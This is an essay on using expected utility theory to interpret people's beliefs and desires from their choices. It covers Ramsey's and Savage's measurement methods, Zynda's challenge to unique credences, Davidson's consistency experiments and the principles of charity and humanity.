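# Expected utility as an assumption for interpreting people: charity and informativeness in attributing beliefs and desires

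## What does it mean to interpret someone as an expected-utility maximiser?

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Its central claim is that a rational person picks the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by how likely the person thinks each result is. The theory began in the seventeenth century with problems about gambling, and most people today encounter it as advice about how to choose. Philosophers also use it to interpret people. They assume that a person chooses more or less as the theory prescribes, then infer what the person believes and wants from those choices. Frank Ramsey did this in 1926 to measure degrees of belief. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis made it part of a general account of how one person can understand another.

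Everybody practises an informal version. Nora glances out of the window and leaves her umbrella at home. Why? Perhaps she thinks it will stay dry. Perhaps she thinks rain is likely, but lugging an umbrella about bothers her more than wet hair does. She might be nearly certain of rain and enjoy walking in it, or believe that the umbrella is broken. Each of these explanations combines a belief with a desire, and each makes leaving the umbrella a sensible thing to do. They also contradict one another about what is going on in Nora's head, and the act by itself does not settle which is right. (She may simply have forgotten the thing, in which case all of them are wrong.)

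Philosophers call this everyday style of explanation folk psychology. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, illustrates the standard pattern with someone who wants coffee and believes that the mug on the table holds coffee. Together, the desire and the belief cause the person to drink from the mug and make the drinking intelligible to other people. Lewis thought decision theory was a systematic, numerical version of this common sense.

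### The terms and the formula

To prefer one option to another is to find the first more desirable or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains what a person chooses, while many economists identify it with the choice itself, or with a disposition to choose.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. An outcome is what an option leads to, given how the world turns out, and its description must include everything about the result that the person cares about. If Nora also cares whether her shoes are new, "wet" is not a complete description of an outcome for her.

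Utility here is a number for how strongly a person wants an outcome. It does not mean pleasure, as the word once did, or welfare, as it often still does. In Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers whatever moves a person to act, including moral commitments, sudden terror and appetite. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades may therefore be maximising utility. Schwarz likewise uses "rational" to mean only that a person's choices make sense given their beliefs and goals, not that the person is selfish.

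The expected utility of an option *A* is then

$$EU(A) = \sum_{j} p(S_j)\, u(O_{A,j})$$

The $S_j$ are the ways the world might turn out, $p(S_j)$ is the person's credence in each, and $u(O_{A,j})$ is the utility of the outcome that *A* produces if $S_j$ is how things are. (Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when the choice itself bears on how likely the states are. An umbrella does not affect the weather, so the plain version will serve.)

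The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an umbrella example with figures that fit Nora. We can set her credence in rain at 0.6 and compare two sets of utilities she might have.

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |

With the first set, taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. With the second set, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Both sets rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the advice changes because the relative sizes of the gaps between them differ, and those relative sizes are what is meaningful in a utility scale. Adding 20 to every number in a column, or tripling them all, changes only the scale's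 zero point or unit, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, so the advice stays the same.

Now run the calculation the other way. Nora has left the umbrella at home, and an interpreter wants to know why. The second set of utilities with a credence of 0.6 accounts for it. So does the first set, if her credence in rain is only 0.3, because leaving the umbrella is then worth 7 against 5. In general, for anyone who would rather be dry than wet, leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility whenever

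$$p(\text{rain}) < \frac{u(\text{free}) - u(\text{carrying})}{u(\text{free}) - u(\text{wet})}$$

The right-hand side is 1/2 for the first set and 2/3 for the second. An interpreter who knew Nora's utilities could use her act to set an upper limit on her credence in rain, and one who knew her credence could learn something about how much she minds the umbrella. If the interpreter knows neither, the act gives only one inequality relating the two unknowns, which isn't enough to determine either.

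More choices bring more inequalities, and we hope that enough of them will determine both unknowns together. This approach relies on axioms, which are conditions on how a person's preferences fit together, whatever they are about. The best-known is transitivity: anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must also prefer tea to cocoa. Someone who preferred cocoa to tea instead would have circular preferences, and a trader could charge them a little for each swap until they were back to their original drink. A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences obey a certain list of axioms, then there are credences and utilities on which the person prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The theorem also specifies how much those credences and utilities can vary while still fitting the preferences. Ramsey and, later, the statistician Leonard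 Savage each found a way to derive both credences and utilities from preferences alone.

This is very useful to an interpreter, who can learn what Nora thinks about the weather without asking her. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives two of the conditions it depends on. At least most of the time, people's choices must reflect their preferences, and their preferences must obey the axioms.

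### Three uses of one theory

The expected-utility formula serves different purposes, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. In *Decision Theory*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes its normative, interpretive and descriptive uses. One of her examples, adapted from Savage, shows how they differ. A man buying a car will pay $200 more for one with a radio, but if the car had come without a radio, he would not have paid $200 to have one installed.

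A normative theorist wants to know what people ought to prefer, and holds that the car buyer should change at least one of his two preferences. A descriptive theorist, usually a psychologist or an economist, wants a model that fits what people do. If buyers reliably behave like this, the model should reproduce the behaviour. An interpretive theorist wants to know whether this man wants the radio or the $200 more. If most of his other preferences suggest that he would rather have the money, then he wants the money more, and the purchase at the dealer's was a lapse.

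The descriptive and interpretive uses differ most clearly when people seem to violate the theory, which experiments show they do in regular ways. Descriptive theorists have mostly kept the outcomes simple, usually as sums of money, and given up the expected-utility formula. The most famous result is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Interpretive theorists have kept the formula and have often given a more complicated account of how the person sees the outcomes. Buchak summarises the difference, in terms she admits are too coarse, by saying that descriptive theorists want to predict what people do, while interpretive theorists want to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

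A normative theorist asks whether a person is rational, while an interpreter assumes that they are in order to work out what they believe and want. Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, argues that we need the assumption of rationality to connect other people's mental states with their behaviour, because we can't observe those states directly. Philosophers call the general policy of assuming that people are reasonable the principle of charity. Buchak's own version is modest, since it requires the car buyer to follow the theory only approximately and allows for mistakes.

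Bermúdez divides the uses of the theory differently. He separates a person's own use of it in deciding what to do from an outsider's use of it to assess the decision, and he treats explanation and prediction together as a third use. Buchak separates explanation from prediction, which suits the present subject better, because a model might predict umbrella-carrying well from, say, the date and the price of umbrellas without attributing any beliefs to anyone.

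### Are utilities real?

Suppose an interpreter reports that being wet has utility 2 for Nora, on a scale where being dry with her hands free has utility 8. Is that a fact about Nora's mind, or shorthand for a list of her preferences?

Buchak calls the first answer psychological realism and the second formalism. Realists hold that utilities correspond to something in the person, most naturally the strength of her desires, just as credences correspond to her beliefs. Formalists hold that no such quantity exists, and that utilities are just a convenient numerical summary of preferences that obey the axioms. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, draws much the same distinction between mentalistic and behaviouristic interpretations, and finds that philosophers typically favour the first and economists the second.

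A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, can hold that a desire is real even though its strength depends partly on the preferences it goes with. Buchak counts this as a form of realism about desires, and the interpreter has as much to find out on this view as on any other form of realism.

On the formalist view, an interpreter has very little to find out. One of the two explanations of Nora's behaviour gave her a credence of 0.6 in rain, and the other gave her 0.3. If both fit all her preferences, a formalist has two equally good summaries and no reason to ask for more. As Buchak remarks, on this view there is nothing interesting there to discover. A realist thinks there is a further question about how likely Nora thought rain was, and that an interpreter who picks the wrong figure has made a mistake about her. That is why Hattiangadi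 and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, rule out any "as if" reading of the theory for radical interpretation, the project of working out what someone believes, wants and means from facts that can be stated without mentioning beliefs, desires or meanings. A radical interpreter wants to know what people actually think, and describing them *as if* they thought it does not provide that.

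If "being dry has more utility for Nora than being wet" only restates that she prefers being dry, it also cannot explain why she prefers it. Bermúdez objects that if utility merely measures preference, and preference is whatever choice reveals, the theory can no longer identify what causes a person to choose one thing over another.

Thoma partly disagrees. She thinks that even people who want folk-psychological explanations should read the preferences in decision theory only as patterns of choice, because the theory needs very detailed preferences, such as one for coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. It is hard to believe that people have such detailed attitudes, and satisfying explanations mention simpler ones, like wanting coffee. On her account, an interpreter should treat the detailed preferences as a record of behaviour and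 infer the simpler desires from it. She remains a realist about desires, since her interpreter is still trying to find out what someone really wants, but she doesn't think the utility numbers represent those desires.

This argument for realism applies only if we are trying to learn what a person believes and wants, since trying to learn this assumes that there are facts about it. A formalist can still use expected utility theory to criticise people's preferences, and Okasha argues that this normative use requires the behaviouristic reading.

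### What a generous interpretation costs

An interpreter has a good deal of freedom. They can raise or lower the credences they attribute to a person, adjust the utilities, and define outcomes to include any circumstance the person might care about.

The interpreter needs some of this room. Schwarz describes a shopper, Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. She then refuses an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. If utilities attach only to mugs and money, no assignment explains both her indecision and her refusal. If she had liked the mugs equally, she would have taken the pound, and if she had liked the red one better, she would not have hesitated in the shop. Yet her behaviour is common, and psychologists call it the endowment effect. Once the interpreter allows that Emily may also care about giving up something she already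 owns, both of her choices fit the formula.

But an interpreter can explain any choice in the same way, by attributing a desire that fits it. Suppose that Nora nearly always takes her umbrella when the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50% or more, but one morning she leaves it behind even though she is almost sure that it will pour. Buchak reads a case like this in the ordinary way, on which Nora minds getting wet much more than carrying the umbrella and made a mistake that morning. An interpreter who wants to avoid attributing mistakes can reply that she wanted to get wet that morning. The formula allows this reply because utility covers anything that motivates a person. If she had taken the umbrella, the interpreter could have explained that by her usual desire to stay dry.

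The ordinary reading can turn out to be wrong. If Nora minds rain more than umbrellas, she will not usually walk into a downpour without one, and an interpreter who sees her do so week after week will have to admit to being wrong about her. The reading without slips runs no such risk, because it can accommodate whatever she does. Every new desire or distinction that an interpreter may bring in lets more behaviour count as rational, so the interpretation excludes less. If the interpreter can make any behaviour come out rational, it excludes nothing. For two of her three uses, Buchak concludes that a norm nobody can violate has no force and that an interpretation on the same terms is uninformative. Someone who heard only that Nora maximises expected utility, in this unrestricted sense, would have no idea whether she is likely to take an umbrella tomorrow.

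## How are beliefs and desires worked out from preferences?

Nora's choice about the umbrella gave the interpreter one inequality with two unknowns, her credence in rain and her utilities. Frank Ramsey got around this problem in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" by using choices in which one of the unknowns cancels out. The interpreter first finds a proposition that the person believes to degree one half, then uses it to measure the person's utilities, and finally uses those utilities to measure the person's other credences.

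### Ramsey's method

Suppose that Nora would rather have a night at the theatre next month than a bus ticket, and that a stranger in another town is about to toss a coin. The interpreter offers her two gambles. One pays the theatre on heads and the bus ticket on tails, and the other swaps the prizes. Nora doesn't mind which she gets. If $b$ is her credence in heads, her indifference means that

$$b\,u(\text{theatre}) + (1-b)\,u(\text{bus}) = b\,u(\text{bus}) + (1-b)\,u(\text{theatre})$$

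which rearranges to

$$(2b-1)\,\big(u(\text{theatre}) - u(\text{bus})\big) = 0$$

She prefers the theatre, so the second factor isn't zero and $b$ must be 1/2. The interpreter had to know which prize she likes better, but not by how much.

The calculation assumes that her credences in heads and tails add up to 1, as does the reconstruction of it in *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride and Marion 2023). It also assumes that each prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Ramsey called a proposition such as "the coin lands heads" ethically neutral, in a sense unrelated to ethics, if the person does not care in itself whether it is true. Two outcomes that differ only in whether the proposition is true are then equally good to her.

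A proposition that Nora does care about can mislead the interpreter. Suppose the gambles depend on whether her sister wins a chess match, and the prizes are champagne and tea. Champagne is worth 10 to Nora if she has a win to celebrate and 6 if she doesn't, while tea is worth 4 either way. Even if she gives her sister an even chance, "champagne if she wins, tea if not" is worth 7 and the reverse is worth 5. She will take the first, and an interpreter who treats the value of champagne as fixed will wrongly conclude that she expects her sister to win. The coin in another town seems a fair candidate for ethical neutrality, although philosophers have often questioned whether that notion is sound.

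The interpreter can now use the coin to build a utility scale. The interpreter assigns 1 to the theatre and 0 to the bus ticket, an arbitrary choice of zero point and unit. Next the interpreter looks for something that Nora finds exactly as good as "theatre if heads, bus ticket if tails". If dinner out is equally good to her, it is worth 0.5. If a concert is exactly as good to her as "theatre if heads, dinner if tails", the concert is worth 0.75. Each round halves a gap, so ten rounds are enough to place any prize she ranks between the bus ticket and the theatre to within a thousandth of the scale.

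Ramsey's general version compares gaps. If Nora is indifferent between "*A* if heads, *D* if tails" and "*B* if heads, *C* if tails", both sides of the equation contain the same factor of one half. MacBride and Marion cancel it and get

$$u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$$

so a single indifference shows that two differences in utility are equal.

Only the weather remains. Nora tells the interpreter that the concert for certain is exactly as good as "theatre if it rains today, bus ticket if not". If $c$ is her credence in rain, then

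$$0.75 = c \times 1 + (1-c) \times 0$$

and her credence is 0.75. For any sure outcome *S* that she finds as good as "*A* if it rains, *B* if not", the rule is

$$c = \frac{u(S) - u(B)}{u(A) - u(B)}$$

The method should give the same credence whatever the prizes. When the prizes are the theatre and dinner, a credence of 0.75 makes the gamble worth 0.875. If Nora instead finds it exactly as good as something worth 0.8, the rule gives a credence of 0.6. An interpreter who gets 0.75 from one pair of prizes and 0.6 from another can conclude that either Nora is not maximising expected utility or she cares about something that the descriptions of the prizes left out. So if the interpreter keeps those descriptions fixed, the method cannot account for every pattern of preference.

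The figure of 0.75 also bears on the umbrella. Leaving it at home made sense only if Nora's credence in rain was below 1/2 on the first set of utilities, or below 2/3 on the second. If she was 0.75 sure of rain that morning, both sets are wrong. Compared with being dry and having her hands free, carrying the umbrella must be more than three-quarters as bad for her as getting wet. (Or she forgot it.)

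Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, distinguishes justifying a theory of belief and desire from measuring the quantities in it, and argues that Ramsey was solving the second problem. On this reading, Ramsey assumed that people roughly follow the expected-utility rule and worked out what their preferences would then reveal about their beliefs and desires. Readers often take him instead to have been arguing that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Ramsey left many of the details unfinished, and compared finishing them to working out seven decimal places of a result that was accurate to only two.

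### What an observer can see

Ramsey's method depends on knowing when a person is indifferent between two options, but indifference can't be observed directly. Offered two gambles that she likes equally, Nora will still take one of them. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage, who gave the theory its best-known form, suggested adding a very small bonus to each option in turn. If the person always takes the option with the bonus, she likes the two options equally. But the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person, so the test, as Savage admitted, begs the question to some extent. Savage still thought it important to determine people's preferences from their decisions rather than from their answers to introspective questions.

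Strict preferences can be hard to observe too. In an example of Savage's, a man on a hot day would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Offered all three, he takes the swim, which doesn't show whether he prefers the shower to the beer. Offering him the shower or the beer afterwards does not help, because he is now choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man write down a full ranking. The experimenter then draws two of the three options at random and gives him whichever he ranked higher, so he has a reason to rank all three honestly.

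### Savage's framework

Savage divides a decision into states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is the same as an outcome in the previous section. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

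| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

In Savage's theory, each act is its row of consequences, so two ways of behaving that have the same consequences in every state count as one act. If you aren't sure whether one bad egg ruins an omelette, you add that question to the states, which makes four of them.

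The first axiom concerns ordering. For any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and the preferences are transitive.

The second is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether the next presidential election matters. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he buys. The official axiom avoids any mention of what he would do if he knew something, since "know" is not a term of the theory. Write $f_E h$ for the act that has the consequences of $f$ if the event $E$ happens and those of $h$ if it does not. Then, for any acts and any event,

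$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f_E h' \succsim g_E h'$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good, in the person's view, as". If two acts have the same consequences outside *E*, it makes no difference what those shared consequences are. Suppose Nora prefers "theatre if it rains, dinner if not" to "concert if it rains, dinner if not". She must keep that preference when a bus ticket replaces dinner in both. Everyone who maximises expected utility obeys this axiom, because an expected utility is a sum with one term for each event, and equal terms on the two sides cancel. Conversely, the axiom lets an interpreter study Nora's preferences about what happens in the rain without worrying about what happens in the dry.

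Two further axioms let the interpreter separate what a person wants from what she believes. Learning that an event has happened must not reverse her preference between consequences, and which event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Savage illustrates the second axiom with a man about to open a brown egg and a white egg. We offer him a dollar if he picks one that turns out to be good, and promise to exchange both eggs for fresh ones whatever happens, so that he has no stake in the eggs themselves. Ramsey used ethically neutral propositions for the same purpose. If the man picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good. He should make the same pick for a penny, if we ignore the trouble of thinking about it.

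Bets like this yield only a ranking of events from less to more probable. To get numbers, Savage assumes in effect that the person can divide the world as finely as they like, for instance by tossing a coin many times. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and Nora thinks them all equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 767 of the sequences, but on any 769 of them than on rain, her credence in rain lies between 0.749 and 0.751. More tosses narrow the interval, and her credence is the number it closes in on. Once the interpreter knows her credences, they can find her utilities by offering her gambles at known odds. Ramsey instead found utilities first and used them to find credences.

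Savage's theorem is that if someone's preferences satisfy the full list of axioms, there are a probability function $p$ and a utility function $u$ such that, for all acts $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succsim g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(f(E_i)) \;\geq\; \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(g(E_i))$$

where the events $E_i$ cover every possibility without overlapping, and are fine enough that each act has a single consequence throughout each of them. Only one probability function will do. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so that $u$ can give way to $au + k$ for any positive number $a$ and any number $k$, and to nothing else. An interpreter with all of Nora's preferences would thus have no choice about her credence in rain, and no choice about the ratios between her differences in utility.

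Davidson thought that the axioms of decision theory help an observer narrow down the pairs of belief and desire that fit someone's actions, but never to just one. Mongin (2011), in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun*, is more optimistic, and uses Savage's system to argue that the theory is free of some of the limits of everyday psychology.

Savage valued the axioms mainly as a way for people to check their own decisions for consistency, and did not intend the theorem as a way to work out what others believe and want. He called the axioms crude and shallow as a description of how people behave. But an interpreter needs them to be at least roughly true of other people, and critics such as Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg deny that they are.

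### Acts that nobody could perform

The theorem concerns preferences among *all* functions from states to consequences. The omelette example has two states and six different consequences, which makes 36 functions. The table contains three of them. Another gives you a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys all your good eggs if it is fine. The theorem assumes that you rank this one too.

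Some of these functions are constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Savage needs them to define preferences between consequences. For example, preferring a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one means preferring the act that produces a six-egg omelette in every state to the act that produces a five-egg omelette in every state. But a cook who has only five good eggs can't perform the first act.

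The difficulty comes from the axioms, not the choice of example. Savage imagines someone who is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. If owning the suit and owning the racket are consequences, she has broken the axiom that news must not reverse preferences between consequences. Savage replies that the real consequences are more like "a refreshing swim with friends" and "sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a brand-new tennis racket" while everyone else swims. News about the location doesn't change which of those she prefers, so she hasn't broken the axiom.

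But the constant act for the first consequence must provide a refreshing swim with friends in every state, including the one in which the picnic is on a dry hilltop. If the interpreter describes consequences thinly, their value changes with the state of the world, and the axiom fails. A description full enough to fix their value means that some of them can't occur in some states, so their constant acts are impossible.

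Someone using the theory to check their own preferences may be willing to imagine a swim on a dry hilltop and judge how good it would be. But an interpreter wants to learn about Nora from her choices, and nobody can offer her this swim. Asking her to imagine it means relying on her testimony about an impossible case, and the method was attractive because it did not depend on what she said about herself. Ramsey's prizes were easier to arrange, since a person can be given a theatre ticket for next month whether today is rainy or sunny. Richard Jeffrey's later theory, in which a person has preferences among propositions, does not need constant acts but gives a weaker uniqueness result.

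### Zynda's alternative

Suppose Nora's preferences satisfy every axiom, even for impossible acts. Savage's theorem then gives exactly one probability function. Zynda argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that we can conclude its values are her credences only if we assume the expected-utility framework, because the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

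The construction is short. Take Nora's probability function $p$ and define a new belief function

$$b(E) = 9\,p(E) + 1$$

which runs from 1, for what she is certain is false, to 10, for what she is certain is true. This is not a probability function, and changing the units won't make it one, because it does not add up. Nora's belief in rain is now 7.75 and her belief in no rain is 3.25. Those sum to 11, yet her belief that it will either rain or not is 10. If she plugged these numbers into the expected-utility formula, her choices could change. So Zynda changes the formula too, and values an act at

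$$V(f) = \sum_i \big(b(E_i)\,u(f(E_i)) - u(f(E_i))\big)$$

Substituting for $b$ gives

$$V(f) = \sum_i \big((9\,p(E_i) + 1)\,u(f(E_i)) - u(f(E_i))\big) = 9 \sum_i p(E_i)\,u(f(E_i))$$

which is nine times the expected utility. Multiplying every value by nine leaves their order alone, so both rules rank all acts in the same way. The bet on rain that Nora found as good as the concert is worth 7.75 × 1 − 1 = 6.75, because the bus ticket adds nothing. The concert for certain is worth 10 × 0.75 − 0.75, which is also 6.75. No choice she could make would favour one description over the other. Savage's uniqueness result still stands, but it is a result about which probability function goes with the expected-utility rule, and it gives no reason to think that Nora follows that rule and not Zynda's.

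How much this matters depends on what credences are. Zynda distinguishes strong and weak realism about them. On the strong version, credences exist independently of preferences, and preferences are evidence about them. There is then a fact about whether Nora's beliefs have the structure of $p$ or of $b$, but we cannot learn which from her preferences. On the weak version, her credences are real at most in the respects shared by all the belief functions that could produce her preferences. Zynda thinks these functions share only an ordering, so it would be a fact that Nora is more confident of rain than of dry weather, but not that she is three times as confident. Buchak equates the weak version with what she calls psychological realism.

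Many people think at first that $b$ is just $p$ written in a different form. Edward Elliott defends a version of that reaction in a draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, by comparing it with length. We normally measure lengths so that they add, so two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. But we could replace each length $m$ by $10^m$, and then the numbers for the two rods would multiply. Physicists would have to rewrite some equations, such as Hooke's law, on which the force in a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. With the new numbers, the old formula would wrongly imply that an unstretched spring exerts a force, because its stretch would be $10^0 = 1$. The rewritten law would correct this and still describe the same springs.

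On this view, Zynda changed the notation for Nora's beliefs and then correctly rewrote the decision rule to match. Elliott also rejects the weak realist practice of keeping only what the different functions share. The multiplying scale for length does not use addition, but it is still a fact that one rod is twice as long as another. Similarly, it could be a fact that Nora is three times as confident of rain as of dry weather, even though Zynda's numbers for these beliefs, 7.75 and 3.25, are not in that ratio.

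Alan Hájek had earlier replied more bluntly that a function that breaks the axioms of probability is not a probability function, so it is not a rival account of what people who think credences should be probabilities have in mind. Elliott objects in a draft that this reply works only if there is exactly one correct way to assign numbers to a person's beliefs. Credences are states of a person, and only the numbers used to represent those states can obey the probability axioms.

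The comparison with length seems right about Zynda's own example, but it doesn't rescue uniqueness, because other rivals are more than changes of notation. One in Elliott's draft uses rank-dependent utility theory, which has a third ingredient besides belief and desire, an attitude to risk. For a bet with two possible prizes, a risk function $r$ adjusts the person's credence in getting the better one:

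$$V = u(\text{worse}) + r\big(c(\text{better})\big)\,\big(u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\big)$$

We can build a rival account of Nora by squaring all her probabilities and letting the risk function $r$ take the square root. Her credence in rain drops to 0.5625 and her credence in dry weather to 0.0625, but $r$ turns them back into 0.75 and 0.25 whenever she chooses, so all her preferences stay the same. On the usual reading of the theory, though, the new account describes her as less confident in each kind of weather and as giving good prizes more weight than her confidence in getting them would justify. An interpreter who prefers the first account therefore needs a reason other than her preferences.

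## How rational must people be before they can be interpreted?

Savage's theorem applies only to people whose preferences obey his axioms, and real people break them. Suppose Nora picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. No utilities fit all three choices. An interpreter must either give up finding out which drink she likes best or decide that at least one choice was a slip. Philosophers who interpret people with decision theory usually call it a slip, citing the principle of charity. They disagree about how much irrationality the principle lets an interpreter explain away, and how much a person can show before she can no longer be interpreted.

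### Davidson's experiments

Donald Davidson spent several years in the 1950s testing decision theory on volunteers, partly with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They wanted to know whether people choose consistently enough for Ramsey's method to measure their credences and utilities. In *Psychology as Philosophy*, Davidson (1971) describes an experiment with Merrill Carlsmith that shaped his view of what such tests can show.

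In each of several sessions, participants chose between every possible pair from a small set of alternatives. The alternatives were complicated enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices, and the experimenters held back all payments until the end so that nobody could learn from wins and losses. Davidson and Carlsmith then counted circular choices like Nora's. These gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. Merely making choices had changed later choices, which is a difficulty for a theory that describes a person's preferences at a single moment.

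The other result was unexpected. When Davidson pooled each person's choices from all the sessions and assumed that they really preferred whichever option in each pair they had chosen more often, almost no inconsistencies remained. People seemed to have had consistent values from the start and to have got better at acting on them. He could not construct a formal theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

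When inconsistencies fade without any teaching, we are inclined to dismiss the early ones as failures of perception or execution, and Davidson thought that up to a point we have to. We can attribute a preference to someone only against a background of other, coherent attitudes. It is therefore unclear what could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, all at the same moment. Davidson compared this to weighing things. If a set of weighings implied that "heavier than" was not transitive, we would sooner blame the scales, though he admitted that preference is a less extreme case. On his view, a large degree of consistency is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so psychologists could not discover that people with beliefs and desires lack it.

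In a later essay, *Hempel on Explaining Action*, he discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants chose between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000, and then between a one-in-five chance of $400 and a one-in-ten chance of $1,000. Almost all took the certain $400 in the first case and the chance of $1,000 in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0, the two choices imply

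$$u(400) > 0.5\,u(1000) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\,u(1000) > 0.2\,u(400)$$

Dividing the second inequality by 0.2 gives $0.5\,u(1000) > u(400)$, which contradicts the first. We could conclude that these people do not maximise expected utility. Or we could suppose, as Tversky suggested, that getting nothing is worse for them when they have turned down a sure $400, and count it as a different outcome. We could treat such experiments as tests of decision theory, but Davidson thought it at least as plausible to assume the theory and treat them as tests of how well the experimenter has identified people's preferences.

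Davidson's experiment with Carlsmith supports him less than it may seem to. The pooled choices could have been full of circular preferences, so it was an empirical finding about those participants that they weren't. Interpreting them charitably was easy because their inconsistencies were few and went away. The experiment doesn't show that we would have to be charitable if the inconsistencies had been many and persistent.

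Davidson's old collaborator Suppes was not persuaded either. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), he found Davidson's remarks on decision theory puzzling, given how thoroughly psychologists had investigated whether preferences are transitive. Suppes saw little difference in principle between inferring the structure of someone's beliefs and inferring the probabilities with which radioactive atoms decay, since neither can be observed directly and both require elaborate experiments. He also rejected Davidson's claim that only creatures with language have beliefs. He thought that a baby learning to crawl soon has beliefs about what it can and can't manage.

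### Charity and humanity

Davidson said that an interpreter must find other people largely consistent and correct by the interpreter's own standards. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) turned that requirement into explicit rules. He imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and proposed six principles for getting from one to the other. Four concern Karl's language, and the other two cover the rest of what he thinks and does.

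Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for his behaviour. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory. The way Karl moves at a given time should have at least as high an expected utility as any other way he could have moved then.

Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire what we think he ought to, since we have no opinion but our own to go by. Lewis preferred to allow for Karl's history rather than give him our own beliefs wherever possible, as a cruder version would. If Karl's evidence has been misleading, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made with the same evidence. A single way of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should lead from our beliefs to roughly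 our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his desires. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects people's methods and values. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

The second principle excludes explanations that the first allows. Leaving her umbrella at home would maximise Nora's expected utility if she believed that rain swerves around her. But nothing in her life could have given her reason to believe this, so a charitable interpreter looks for another explanation.

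Lewis did not expect anyone to satisfy these principles perfectly. He divided the common-sense theory behind them into a definition and an empirical claim. By definition, something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires only if it conforms "more or less" to the principles. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has such a system. Lewis thought this claim so well confirmed that we take it for granted, but Karl could still turn out to have no beliefs. If no attribution satisfies all the principles and several compromises do about equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. Lewis's example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he added that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", since Karl is one member of a kind and not a unique being.

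Richard Grandy had made understandable error central to interpretation a year before Lewis's paper, in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Under his principle of humanity, an interpreter should understand a person so that the connections among the person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar to our own as possible, whether or not the beliefs are true. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he isn't a philosopher. Out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, a philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party. An interpreter who wanted Paul's statement to be true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy thought it much better to attribute a mistake we can explain than a true belief that Paul had no way of knowing was true.

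Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treated charity as a special case of a rule to attribute beliefs and practices that we can explain. On his account, the two rules lead to the same attributions early in an investigation, when we know too little about people to explain their errors.

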